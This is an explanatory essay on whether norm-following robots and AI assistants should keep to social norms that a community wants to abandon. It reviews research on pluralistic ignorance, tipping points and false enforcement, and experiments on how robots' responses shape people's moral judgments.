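# Should robots and AI systems that follow social norms keep to norms a community wants to abandon?

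## What is the dilemma?

A social norm is an informal rule of behaviour that people in a group follow because they expect one another to follow it. Engineers who build robots and AI assistants for offices, hospitals and homes increasingly want their machines to detect and follow such norms. Machines that do this are called norm-compliant. But people often follow norms they would like to be rid of. A machine that follows such a norm may help it persist, and a machine that breaks it may annoy or unsettle the people it serves. In 2023 the philosophers Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert described this problem, using a workplace example, as one of seven troubles with norm-compliant robots.

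### The robot that gives instructions

Coggins and Steinert imagine a company where almost everyone agrees that women and men should lead on equal terms. In practice, the staff listen less carefully to a woman's instructions, question her more, or disparage her behind her back, and many of them do not notice that they do this. Coggins and Steinert base their explanation on leadership research, which suggests that people expect leaders to be assertive and dominant but women to be deferential and compassionate. A woman who leads the way her male colleagues do therefore violates people's expectations of women, and colleagues and superiors tend to rate her lower for it.

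The company now wants a robot that issues instructions, and it asks the staff how the robot should sound. They recommend a masculine voice, while for a robot with a more communal job they recommend a feminine one. Coggins and Steinert cite work by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon for the claim that people hear male-coded voices as more authoritative, so the staff are picking what sounds right to them and mean no harm. But the finished robot reinforces the idea that men make better leaders, and it makes the staff appear to endorse a norm they have disowned.

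Suppose the company instead gives the robot a feminine voice, or programs it to remind people to treat women in charge with equal respect. Some staff may then dislike taking orders from it, or find the reminders irritating, and complain without seeing that their complaint conflicts with their own commitment to fairness.

The company is invented, and Coggins and Steinert report no trial of such a robot. But the case shows how a designer could consult people honestly and still end up with a norm that those people say they reject.

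Coggins and Steinert use the sociologist Allan Johnson's 1997 idea of "paths of least resistance" to explain why people might keep doing what they have agreed to stop. Someone crossing a familiar city takes the route she knows, since it gets her there and finding a route that may be better takes effort. Changing a familiar way of acting also takes effort, and it meets resistance from other people. An employee who wants to change how the office treats women has to notice the habit in herself first, and then perhaps challenge a colleague who hasn't noticed it in himself and may take it badly.

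### What makes a rule a social norm

Coggins and Steinert rely on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms. She defines a social norm as a rule of behaviour that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most people in their reference network follow it and believe most of those people think one ought to follow it. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. A person's reference network is roughly the people whose conduct and opinions matter to them.

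A new employee meets her colleagues and puts out her hand to shake hands. She does it because she expects them to do the same and to think badly of anyone who doesn't. If she learned that nobody in the office shakes hands, or that nobody minds either way, she would have no reason to keep doing it.

She may think handshakes are an unhygienic custom that nobody should have to put up with. That is her personal normative belief, which is not part of Bicchieri's definition, so she can detest handshakes and still follow the norm flawlessly.

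There is some evidence that the three can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) describes a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur of discriminatory behaviour, in which people were influenced mainly by what they believed society thought they should do, ahead of what they personally thought. Bicchieri (2014) claims more generally in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that people tend to act on what they take their group to believe, even when they are indifferent or opposed to it themselves. She adds that many studies have looked for a link between personal normative beliefs and behaviour and failed to find one. For a designer, this means that a survey of private opinion and a recording of public behaviour can give opposite answers about the same norm even when both are accurate.

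The definition uses "most" loosely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, each person needs to believe only that a sufficiently large part of the group conforms, and people differ over how large that part must be. A stronger version of the second condition adds that others may punish those who don't conform.

Geoffrey Brennan and three colleagues define norms differently. They hold that a norm exists in a group only if a significant proportion of its members personally favour the rule, and a significant proportion know this. On their account, shaking hands would not be a norm if everyone privately disliked it, even if they all did it. Bicchieri's definition suits the present problem better, because it allows for norms that many people follow but hardly anyone supports.

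Her own 2014 chapter raises a difficulty about the handshake, because it uses greetings as an example of a convention, which she distinguishes from a social norm. In her simple game, each person scores 1 if everyone uses the local greeting. If one person deviates, she scores 0 and the others score 1 − ε, where ε is so close to zero that they do not notice the loss. The deviator looks uncouth, but nobody punishes her. When someone breaks a social norm, she harms others, and they respond with ridicule, gossip or worse.

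Another case in the same chapter lies between a convention and a social norm. Two people want to use the same signal, but each prefers a different one, and they have settled on the one that she likes less. If he then deviates, she scores −1 instead of 0, because coordination has failed and her sacrifice was for nothing. Bicchieri thinks it reasonable to expect sanctions then. An employee is in much the same position if she hates being touched but puts out her hand anyway, and the other person keeps his in his pocket. So the handshake is a convention in some places and a social norm in others, depending on whether people take a withheld hand as an insult. Coggins and Steinert treat it as a norm, and it is one in the office in this example.

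### Three ways for a norm to be unwanted

An unwanted norm is one that a group still follows although most of its members would prefer it gone. Bicchieri explains how this can happen with the example of killing a female relative to restore a family's honour. Each member would most like everyone to give up the norm, but would rather keep it along with everyone else than break it alone. No one gains by abandoning it first, so the group can keep following it indefinitely.

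Groups arrive in that position by different routes, and the route matters to what a machine should do.

Everyone in the office may dislike shaking hands but think the others like it, so the handshakes continue. Psychologists call this misjudgment pluralistic ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study by Robyn Dawes in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Members of such a group hold strong but false normative expectations.

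In another office, the staff have all told each other at a meeting that they would be glad to stop shaking hands. The next morning a visitor arrives and they all shake hands as before. They are right about each other's opinions, but their behavior hasn't caught up. Coggins and Steinert's dilemma arises in this kind of case, because they use the path of least resistance to explain why a community keeps following a norm it already acknowledges it should drop.

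Or the members may be divided. Most of the office would drop the handshake, and a sizeable minority values it as a mark of respect. Nobody has misread anybody, and for the minority it is no mere habit. (If the office split down the middle, the handshake would not count as an unwanted norm, which takes a majority against it.)

The staff meeting case doesn't fit Bicchieri's definition easily. If all the colleagues know that nobody thinks they ought to shake hands, the normative expectation has gone, and by her conditions the handshake should no longer be a social norm. There are two possible explanations. Bicchieri observes that people hold many norms as "default rules", which they apply automatically in familiar situations until conforming becomes plainly too burdensome. Such a rule could last at least a while after the beliefs that supported it have gone. Alternatively, the staff may reject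 the norm in general but still hold one another to it in particular cases. This explanation fits the company with the robot rather well, because people who sincerely favour equal treatment but still mark a woman down for being forceful are enforcing an expectation. The difference matters in practice, because a few reminders might be enough to end a habit, but if people still expect one another to follow the norm, they will complain when somebody breaks it.

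The dilemma is different when colleagues misjudge what the others think of a norm. Complying is probably worse in this case, because the norm survives on apparent support and a robot that shakes hands adds to it. Coggins and Steinert warn that the robot may serve as "false evidence of a disliked norm's popularity". Deviating should cause less trouble, because few people are attached to the norm, though some may still object aloud for fear of what the others think. Telling people what their colleagues actually believe could also help, unlike in the office with the staff meeting, where the staff already know.

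In the divided office, a robot that offers to shake hands displeases the majority, and one that doesn't displeases the minority. Both effects may be exactly as Coggins and Steinert describe, but the people affected no longer share a goal. The question becomes whose wishes should prevail, which raises two other problems they list, paternalism and the tyranny of the majority.

### Why designers want machines to follow norms

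The dilemma matters because there are several good reasons to build machines that follow social norms. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, argues in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that norms guide what people do, let them predict what will happen and settle who should do what. A robot that knew the norms of its surroundings would be better at predicting what people will do. Malle also thinks people would trust robots to mind toddlers or look after elderly parents only if the robots understood human behaviour and responded to it appropriately.

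Norms also help people predict what a robot will do. When someone fails to cope with a norm, others struggle to understand what he is doing, and according to *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), people often see robots this way. If a receptionist robot stares at a visitor's outstretched hand, the visitor cannot tell whether the robot is broken or waiting for a command. A contribution to the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision (RCV2013)* (2014) gives technology acceptance as another motive for programming robots to be aware of norms, although it adds that people may be willing to overlook a robot's social missteps.

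Others state the aim more strongly. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) argues that robots entering a human community must conform to its norms, because no such community can exist without them. Matthias Scheutz, who works on human-robot interaction at Tufts University, argues in Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024) that "norm alignment" is the better term for the problem of making machines behave consistently with human values.

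Engineers are still some way from building robots that follow unspoken norms. The benchmark *NormAct* (2026) tests whether the software that plans a robot's actions follows such norms while carrying out another task. In scenes that called for returning a shared object, the planners reached their assigned goal 62.7% of the time but never followed the norm. In scenes that called for washing used dishes, they reached the goal 64.7% of the time and again never followed the norm. When the researchers stated the rule, compliance rose to 50.0% for returning objects and 42.7% for washing dishes. These planners could often follow a norm when it was stated, but seldom did so unprompted. As long as that holds, a person has to choose which norms to state, and is responsible for choosing an unwanted one.

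Coggins and Steinert criticise an assumption they find throughout this literature, that norms represent good behaviour. Malle comes close to making it. His answer to the question of whose norms a robot should learn is "obviously, the norms of its community". He does not advocate blind conformity, and he points out that people know when one norm overrides another. But overriding a norm is different from wanting to abandon it. Someone with a sprained wrist is excused from shaking hands, but the custom itself remains in place.

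His proposals for teaching robots have the same gap. A robot would learn norms partly from instruction and partly by watching what people regularly do and how sharply they react when someone does otherwise. Regular behaviour is a guide to empirical expectations, and sharp reactions are a guide to normative ones, but neither would show that people privately wished they could stop following the norm.

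Coggins and Steinert are clearly right that a social norm isn't necessarily good. Norms that discriminate against women and minorities are still social norms. Even the handshake, they note, spreads germs and makes people touch others when they would rather not, and it persists largely because others think it proper. Bicchieri thinks people have an ingrained tendency to infer how things ought to be done from how they are done.

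Their criticism doesn't refute the whole case for norm-compliant machines, though. Even a bad norm can make behavior predictable and help people coordinate. In an office where everyone shakes hands, a visitor finds it easier to deal with a robot that does the same, even if everyone there wishes they didn't. Designers face a dilemma because complying with unwanted norms has these benefits as well as drawbacks.

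### The argument in steps

Coggins and Steinert make their point in running prose. Set out in order, it comes to this:

1. If a machine complies with an unwanted norm, it strengthens the norm.
2. If a machine deviates from the norm, it causes social tension, meaning discomfort, complaint, loss of trust or open conflict.
3. The machine must either comply or deviate.
4. Strengthening an unwanted norm is bad, and so is causing social tension.
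5. Therefore, whatever the machine does, the outcome is bad.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject or weaken one of the first four lines. Coggins and Steinert put the first two more cautiously. They write that norm-compliant robots "may inadvertently reinforce" paths of least resistance, and that straying from such a path "can and often does generate social tension". On this reading, the argument shows only that each option carries a risk. A designer would then want to know how large each risk is, since one could be much larger than the other.

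Coggins and Steinert want work on norm-compliant robots to continue, but they offer only what they call preliminary mitigation strategies, such as updating a robot's norms over time and involving users in its design. They suggest specific remedies for several of the seven troubles they identify, but none for the path of least resistance. The imaginary company was already involving users when it asked its staff about the voice.

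Each premise is tested separately below. The first requires that people treat a machine's conduct as evidence of what their group does or approves of, and it is not obvious that they treat a robot's handshake as they would a colleague's. The second depends on how people react when a machine, rather than a person, breaks a norm, and the remark about forgiven missteps suggests that they may react mildly. A receptionist robot without arms neither shakes hands nor refuses to, so the third is not the plain logic it appears to be. The fourth treats all social tension as harmful, but a community that gives up an old norm will probably go through some tension, and may prefer that to keeping the norm.

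## Why do unwanted norms last, and what ends them?

A robot that shakes hands can help keep the custom going only by adding to whatever already sustains it. Handshakes could persist for at least four reasons. People may misjudge what their colleagues think, be afraid to be the first to stop, hide their own doubts by criticising people who refuse, or just be used to the custom. All four can be present in one office, but no single remedy works for all of them.

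### Misjudging what others think

In the office where everyone dislikes handshakes but thinks the others like them, the mistake sustains itself. A new employee would rather not shake hands, but she sees her colleagues doing it and concludes that they approve, so she shakes hands too and keeps her opinion to herself. Her colleagues, who each once reasoned the same way, now see one more person who seems to approve.

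The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's own preference in public because of social pressure. A single person can do this, whereas pluralistic ignorance is a state of a whole group. It can arise without anyone lying if people just stay silent.

In 1993 Prentice and Miller reported that most college students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students to be. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy cite this finding as a standard case of pluralistic ignorance in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). The finding doesn't quite show that heavy drinking was an unwanted norm, because students could overestimate each other's enthusiasm and still mostly enjoy drinking. O'Gorman's 1975 study found that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation, so a white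 opponent of segregation probably felt more alone than he was.

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested what happens when people learn the truth, which neither finding shows. They ran the study in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives did. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his session. Each man answered anonymously, on his phone, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. Overall, 87% of the men agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

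The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their own session. Each man next chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among the men who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. Seeing the figure raised the sign-up rate by 57%, from a base of 21%, among men who had guessed too low, and made no difference to the others.

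Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. In the uninformed group, 6% reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% that they had interviewed for one. In the informed group, the figures were 10 and 5 percentage points higher. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had such jobs, relied on husbands' reports, and lost about a quarter of the original sample. But the informed men still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support, so the correction had lasted.

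The men probably meant what they told the researchers, rather than just saying what sounded enlightened. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national online survey of about 1,500 young married men. Of those asked directly, 82% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, although only 4% had a wife who did. Other respondents saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported, so they didn't have to reveal their view on any one of them. The researchers then compared lists with and without the statement on women's work to estimate support for it. The estimate was 80%, nearly the same as when men were asked directly.

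In another of the researchers' tests, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between telephoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of the women who received no information, 18% chose the malls. When the company first told women that 82% of young married men approved of women working outside the home, the share was 15 percentage points higher.

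False beliefs about other people's opinions were therefore holding some of these men and women back. Correcting those beliefs removed one obstacle but didn't end the norm. Even among the informed men, only about a third signed up, in a group where 87% had approved. Some of them had wives who already worked from home, and a man can think women should be allowed to work without wanting this particular service.

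The mistake may have lasted because men rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, as most reported in another national survey. Men who rarely discussed it misjudged the others badly, while those who often did were close to right.

### Fear of going first

Even staff who have told each other that they would gladly stop shaking hands may each wait for someone else to stop first. The first person to stop has to put up with an awkward pause and the visitor's puzzled look. Once most of the office has stopped, others can join in without that awkwardness.

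In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) recreated this situation with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 people. In each round a computer paired the members of each group, and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then the payoffs changed for one person after another, at random, until everyone would earn more from green. Two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first person to switch paid the most.

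All the participants knew how the payoffs were changing and how fast, which rules out pluralistic ignorance. Yet all six groups kept to blue when the penalty was large compared with the gain from green, so fear of going first was enough to preserve a norm that everyone knew was bad for them all.

Andreoni and colleagues then kept the payoffs the same and tried other ways to help the groups change. When members could state their preferred colour in a poll midway through, five groups out of six switched to green. When the instructions described which colour most people in other groups had preferred at each stage, four out of six switched. Both measures gave people a reason to expect that others were about to switch. When members instead got faster news of what everyone was choosing, only one group in six switched, and fewer people tried to start a change, probably because they could see at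 once that most others were still choosing blue.

The people who went first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. Most of them earned less as a result, and even in groups that changed, the large majority would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. A bonus for early movers produced more of them, but only three of six groups switched, because a change also needs people who get no bonus but are almost as willing to switch as the early movers.

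### Criticising others to hide one's own doubts

People usually criticise someone who breaks a norm because they want the norm kept, but Willer and colleagues propose that some do it to look like sincere supporters, which they call false enforcement. These people go along with the norm only to fit in, and worry that others can tell. They have noticed that real supporters criticise those who break the norm, so they do the same. In the office, a man who hates shaking hands might joke about the colleague who won't. Those who hear such criticism conclude that the norm has one more supporter, and feel more pressure to conform and to criticise others.

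They tested this on 52 students with non-alcoholic wine. Each student tasted three cups, two of the same wine and one of that wine with vinegar in it. Before rating them, the student saw four other tasters' ratings on a screen. All four praised one of the identical wines and rated the other below the vinegary one. A fifth taster, who rated after the student, gave the identical wines the same mark. The student then graded the five tasters on their skill. Half of the students did this publicly and half anonymously.

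Of the 51 students with usable results, 27 conformed to the majority by rating one of the identical wines below the other. These conformists favoured the tasters who had agreed with the majority when they graded in public, but favoured the dissenter when they graded anonymously. Students who hadn't conformed favoured the dissenter in both settings.

The students chose whether to conform, but the researchers assigned public or anonymous grading at random. That makes it hard to explain the conformists' reversal except as a show put on for the others. The sample was small, though, and the students risked little more than looking like poor judges of wine. Willer and colleagues got a similar result when students evaluated an academic text, and a third study found that people do take enforcers for true believers. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan are more doubtful in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, citing accounts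 in which audiences readily suspect that an enforcer has something to hide. If that suspicion is common, false enforcement won't create much false support.

The other five tasters were computer simulations, but the students thought they were people in the room. Software can evidently make people conform when they don't know it is software.

According to Willer and colleagues, false enforcement also makes an unwanted norm harder to end. A norm that rests only on a misjudgment of what others want can collapse once people learn the truth, but enforcement gives them something real to fear. An employee who learns that most of her colleagues dislike handshakes may still be afraid to refuse one if she has just heard two of them mock someone for doing so.

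*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy, 2005) uses a computer simulation to explore how such enforcement spreads when a few fanatics support a norm and the vast majority oppose it. The norm never took hold if all the simulated people could see one another. If each could see only the nearest neighbours, it could start in one place and spread from there. Adding fanatics, or links between distant people, made the norm less likely to spread. So a department that rarely deals with the rest of its company could be stuck with a norm that would not have caught on across the whole company.

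People who want a norm gone can also enforce it simply to avoid the disruption of changing it. In one condition, Andreoni and colleagues let participants choose the penalty for mismatched colours. Those who wanted green had reason to lower it, but the penalties rose over time, and five of the six groups stayed with blue. The researchers' analysis suggests that people wanted to avoid the losses of a transition, and that they were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot to a mismatch. Similarly, an office worker who would be happy never to shake hands again might still keep the custom going to avoid a month of awkward greetings.

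### Habit

An employee may also shake hands out of habit, following what Bicchieri calls a default rule. When she offers a visitor her hand, nobody remarks on it, so nothing prompts her to reconsider.

There is less evidence that habit sustains norms by itself than there is for the other three causes. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* simulates 1,000 people who tend to stick with what they already do. A new behaviour didn't spread within 50,000 time steps if fewer than 19% of them were committed to it, and it spread quickly if more than 25% were. These figures show how many committed people a change needs, but not how long a habit would last after everyone had agreed to drop it.

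The handshake suggests that habit alone is not very strong. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* cites it as an age-old norm that suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 broke out. People who had shaken hands all their lives managed to stop. But the pandemic gave everyone the same public reason at the same time, and refusing a hand was no longer an insult. Staff who have only agreed at a meeting to stop shaking hands have much less help in breaking the habit.

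### How a minority can change a norm

If people decide whether to follow a norm by looking at others, a small change can sometimes cause a large one. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this with a simple model. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of others who must act before he does. In the notation of *Modelling social norms*, slightly simplified, x(t) is the share of people who have dropped the norm at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below x. Then

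x(t + 1) = F(x(t)),

and the group settles when F(x) = x.

In a hypothetical office, ten colleagues shake hands. One will stop regardless of the others, another will stop once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten stop, one after another. A second office is the same, except that the colleague who would have stopped after one other person waits for two instead. There, the first colleague stops and nobody follows. The two offices have almost the same mix of opinions but end up with opposite customs, so an observer who saw nine out of ten people shaking hands couldn't tell how close the norm was to collapse.

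In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for the tipping point, the share of people who must depart from a norm before the rest follow. Estimates from earlier theories and field studies ranged from 10% to 40%. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each earned ten cents if their names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. A committed minority then typed a different name for the rest of the game.

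In five groups, the minority made up at most 21% of the players, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five groups, the minority made up at least 25%, and most of the other players switched. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over 72% to 100% of the other players. In one pair of groups, one more person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

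Centola and colleagues call the committed minority "confederate participants" in their supplement and state that they all entered the same pre-arranged name, but do not specify whether a person or a program entered it. The other players couldn't tell a confederate from an ordinary player. The experiment therefore shows how much influence a committed quarter of the group can have when everyone takes them for ordinary members, but it provides no evidence about a minority that everyone recognises as machines.

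Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% tipping point can vary. In their mathematical model, each person uses the name she has met most often in her last M encounters. When M is about 12, the model predicts 80% of the players' choices and gives a tipping point of about 24%. When M is 100, the tipping point rises to 40%. A long memory works rather like habit, because someone who has met the old name a hundred times must meet the new one many times before she switches.

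The tipping point also depends on which option people prefer. Suppose matching on the new name is worth 2 points and matching on the old one is worth 1, and a player has recently met the old name 60% of the time and the new one 40%. She can expect 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points from the old name and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from the new one, so she switches although the old name is still more common. When everyone has this preference, a committed minority of less than 10% is enough to tip the group in the model. This is encouraging for communities with an unwanted norm, since by definition most of their members would prefer the alternative.

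### Why names are easier to change than moral norms

The choice of a name for a face is arbitrary, a convention in Bicchieri's sense, and nobody thinks less of a player who types a different one. The Saudi husbands faced a different kind of norm, because a man whose wife took a job had reason to fear his neighbours' disapproval. Disapproval makes it harder to be the first to break a norm. It can also come from people who value the norm for its own sake and won't give it up merely because most others have.

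Andreoni and colleagues' experiment covers the expense. They calculate the tipping point as

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p,

where b is what a person gains from the new behaviour and p is the maximum penalty for being out of step. If the gain is 40% of the penalty, the tipping point is 30%. If the gain is only 14% of the penalty, it is 43%. In groups with tipping points of 23% and 30%, eleven out of twelve changed, whereas none of the six groups at 43% did. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 groups out of 24, counting those that set their own penalties, and the chance of change dropped sharply above about 35%. A harsher penalty means that more people must go first, and it also makes each of them less willing to.

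But the penalty was money, and nobody in the laboratory thought choosing green was wrong. For norms that people are attached to, the best available work is theoretical. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, in *The promise and the peril of using social influence* (2020), model how communities might abandon female genital cutting. Families in their model want to do what other families do, partly because it affects whom their children can marry. They also differ in how much they value the practice itself, so each has its own threshold for how many other families must stop before it will. Depending on how these thresholds are spread, there may be no tipping point, even though every family cares a great deal about what the others do.

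For example, in a made-up office of 100 employees, 20 will stop shaking hands whatever the others do, 20 will stop once 20 people have, and the other 60 value the handshake and will stop only once 70 people have. The first 20 stop, the next 20 follow, and the process ends at 40.

Suppose a campaign can persuade 30 people to stop for good. If it picks the 30 who are most willing, the office still ends up at 40, because those 30 would have stopped anyway. If it persuades 30 of the reluctant ones, 50 have stopped, the 20 with low thresholds bring the number to 70, and the last 30 then stop too. Efferson and colleagues also conclude from their model that targeting reluctant people can work better, and note that real campaigns against cutting have tended to work with the communities most open to change. But they warn that reluctant people can be hard to persuade. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese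 communities, the strongest supporters of cutting were the least likely to respond. In their simulations, choosing people at random is often the safest option, particularly when people mix mainly with others who share their attitudes.

Attempts to end a norm can also strengthen it. In 1956 a council of local leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned female genital cutting. People widely saw the council as a tool of the colonial authorities, and over the next three years thousands defied the ban. Some girls cut each other with razor blades. Efferson and colleagues attribute this partly to people asserting their identity against outsiders. When their model includes a wish to differ from another group, change usually spreads much less, and one group may keep the harmful practice because the other has dropped it.

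### An illustration with machines

A simple example with invented numbers can illustrate the effect of adding machines to such a group. An office has N = 100 people, who can all see one another. Most of them will stop shaking hands once a share t = 30% of those they observe have stopped. Without machines, 30 people must stop first.

The company now brings in M = 20 robots. Let w be the weight that people give to a robot, compared with a person, when they judge how common handshakes are. A robot counts as much as a person if w = 1 and not at all if w = 0.

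If the robots comply and shake hands, they enlarge the group that people observe without adding anyone who has stopped. The number of people who must go first becomes

t(N + wM) = 0.3 × (100 + 20) = 36 when w = 1.

If the robots deviate by visibly declining to shake hands, they count among those who have stopped. The number of people who must go first is then

tN − (1 − t)wM = 30 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 when w = 1.

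If the robots abstain, for instance because they have no arms, nobody counts them either way and the number stays at 30.

| Number of people who must go first | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots comply | 36 | 33 | 30 |
| Robots abstain | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Robots deviate | 16 | 23 | 30 |

Complying robots raise the requirement by twM, and deviating robots lower it by (1 − t)wM, which is the larger amount whenever t is below one half. At w = 1, the robots add 6 if they comply and subtract 14 if they deviate. With a threshold of 60%, compliance would have the larger effect, raising the requirement from 60 to 72, while deviation would lower it only to 52. Andreoni and colleagues' formula always gives a tipping point below one half when the new behaviour is better for people, so a deviating robot would normally do more to end an unwanted norm than a complying one would do to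 preserve it.

The robots matter only if the number of people willing to go first falls within a certain range. At w = 1, if 10 people are willing, the handshake survives whatever the robots do. With 20, it ends only if the robots deviate. With 33, it ends unless they comply, and with 40 it ends whatever they do. A large enough fleet could end the handshake even if nobody were willing to go first. At w = 1, 43 deviating robots would be enough for the staff to follow them, because they would make up just over 30% of everyone in the office.

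A large fleet of complying robots could have the opposite effect. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* describes a model in which two groups hold different opinions and never change their minds. While one group is small, the other can suddenly win over everyone else if it is large enough. Once the first group passes a critical size, the other can gain support only gradually. A robot programmed always to shake hands is committed in this sense, since it will continue after every human in the office has stopped.

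The illustration gives everyone the same threshold and leaves out disapproval, so its figures shouldn't guide anyone's choice of robots. It does show how much a robot's effect on the norm depends on w. At w = 0, all three designs leave the requirement at 30, and a complying robot does nothing to preserve the norm. A robot that people regard as speaking for management might have a weight above 1. The weight could be negative if staff want to be unlike the robots, as rival groups want to be unlike each other in Efferson and colleagues' model. None of the experiments described above gives a value for w, because the participants in all of them were dealing with people or believed they were.

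## Does a machine that follows an unwanted norm strengthen it?

Experiments show that machines can change what people call acceptable, at least for a few minutes, and that several machines together can make people feel pressure to agree. There is much less evidence for the first premise of the dilemma, that a machine which quietly follows an unwanted norm makes the norm last longer.

A machine that follows an unwanted norm could strengthen it in several ways. When the office robot offers a handshake, the staff may take it as a sign that the office still approves of the custom. A colleague who was about to say she would rather stop may keep quiet. The robot may also remind people of the custom or correct those who neglect it. Its manufacturer may sell robots with the same greeting to a thousand other offices. A personal assistant that has learnt its user's old habits may keep suggesting them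 after she has begun to change her mind.

### Taking a robot's conduct as evidence

An employee can learn something from a colleague's handshake because the colleague had a choice. From a robot's handshake, they can learn only what its designers or the company decided. If the staff assume that the designers studied the office first, they will still correctly infer that the designers found people shaking hands there. They will be wrong only if they also conclude that their colleagues like the custom, and Coggins and Steinert worry that the robot's handshake gives false evidence of that.

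The threshold example gave each robot a weight w relative to a person. Staff who reasoned carefully would give very little weight to any robot after the first, since twenty robots running one program reflect a single decision. But people don't always reason carefully about machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers while knowing that they were computers.

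The same review describes a "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they believe is artificial, exploit it more readily and feel less guilty about doing so. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others, participants repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Some played against a person and some against a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. The bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the researchers told participants they were playing with a bot, even though the bots behaved the same way.

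A cooperation game is very different from an office greeting, but the result gives some reason to expect w to be below 1 when people know they are dealing with a machine. People will recognise a robot that greets them as a machine, but they may not realise that an AI wrote an email. Suppose everyone in a company lets an AI assistant draft their emails, and it opens each one with an old-fashioned phrase that the staff find absurd. Each recipient would think a colleague had chosen the phrase and would give it full weight. An assistant that writes in people's names could therefore do more to preserve an unwanted norm than a robot in the lobby.

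### A robot that seems willing to break a rule

The most direct experiments on robots and norms concern the opposite case, in which a robot weakens a norm that people want. In *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) reports two that he ran with Tom Williams at the Colorado School of Mines. They were interested in robots that ask about an ambiguous instruction before checking whether they should obey it. If someone tells such a robot to punch "the student" and two students are present, it asks which one. The question makes the robot sound willing, even though it would refuse to punch either.

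In the first experiment, 60 Americans recruited online read about a robot standing in front of two important laboratory computers. They rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one. Half of them then imagined telling it to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether to destroy the left or the right one. The other half imagined the same conversation about inspecting a computer. Everyone then rated the destruction again, and the ratings rose more among those who had imagined the order to destroy.

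The second experiment used videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, being ordered to knock a computer over. At first the 58 participants firmly rejected the idea, rating it about 2 out of 7 on average. Ratings rose more in the group that watched Pepper ask which computer to knock over. The difference between the groups was about one standard deviation (plausible range 0.5 to 1.6), which is a large effect for a ten-second video. These participants only watched somebody else talk to the robot, yet their ratings shifted about as much as those of the readers who had imagined talking to it themselves. A robot in an office could similarly affect people who merely overhear it.

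But the robot's question may not have caused the shift. In the video, a polite and apparently reasonable person gives the order, and viewers may have concluded that he had a good reason or that the computer was already broken. The comparison group heard a harmless order as well as a harmless question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the question from that of the order. Jackson raises these possibilities himself, and adds that the participants only filled in a questionnaire, which didn't test whether they would knock over a computer themselves.

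The experiments suggest that a robot that appears ready to break a norm can make the norm look weaker. They provide less evidence that a robot makes a norm look stronger by following it. That effect may well be harder to show, because people already expect the norm to be followed and so learn little when a robot follows it.

### Refusing, reminding and correcting

A later experiment comes closer to testing a machine that upholds a norm. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, showed each of 80 people one of two videos. In both, a man arrives at an empty office, says he deserves a bonus for being the only one working, and tells the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. In one, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it replies that it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

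People who saw the refusal rated it less permissible for the robot to steal the box. The data were about 19 times as likely if the refusal lowered the ratings as if it made no difference. The man gives the same order in both videos, so the order can't explain the result. This removes the main doubt about the earlier experiments. But participants rated the theft only once, after the video, and no third group rated it without seeing Pepper respond, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm against stealing, or the question may have weakened it. Jackson and Williams therefore claim only that their robot reinforced the norm "or at least avoided weakening" it.

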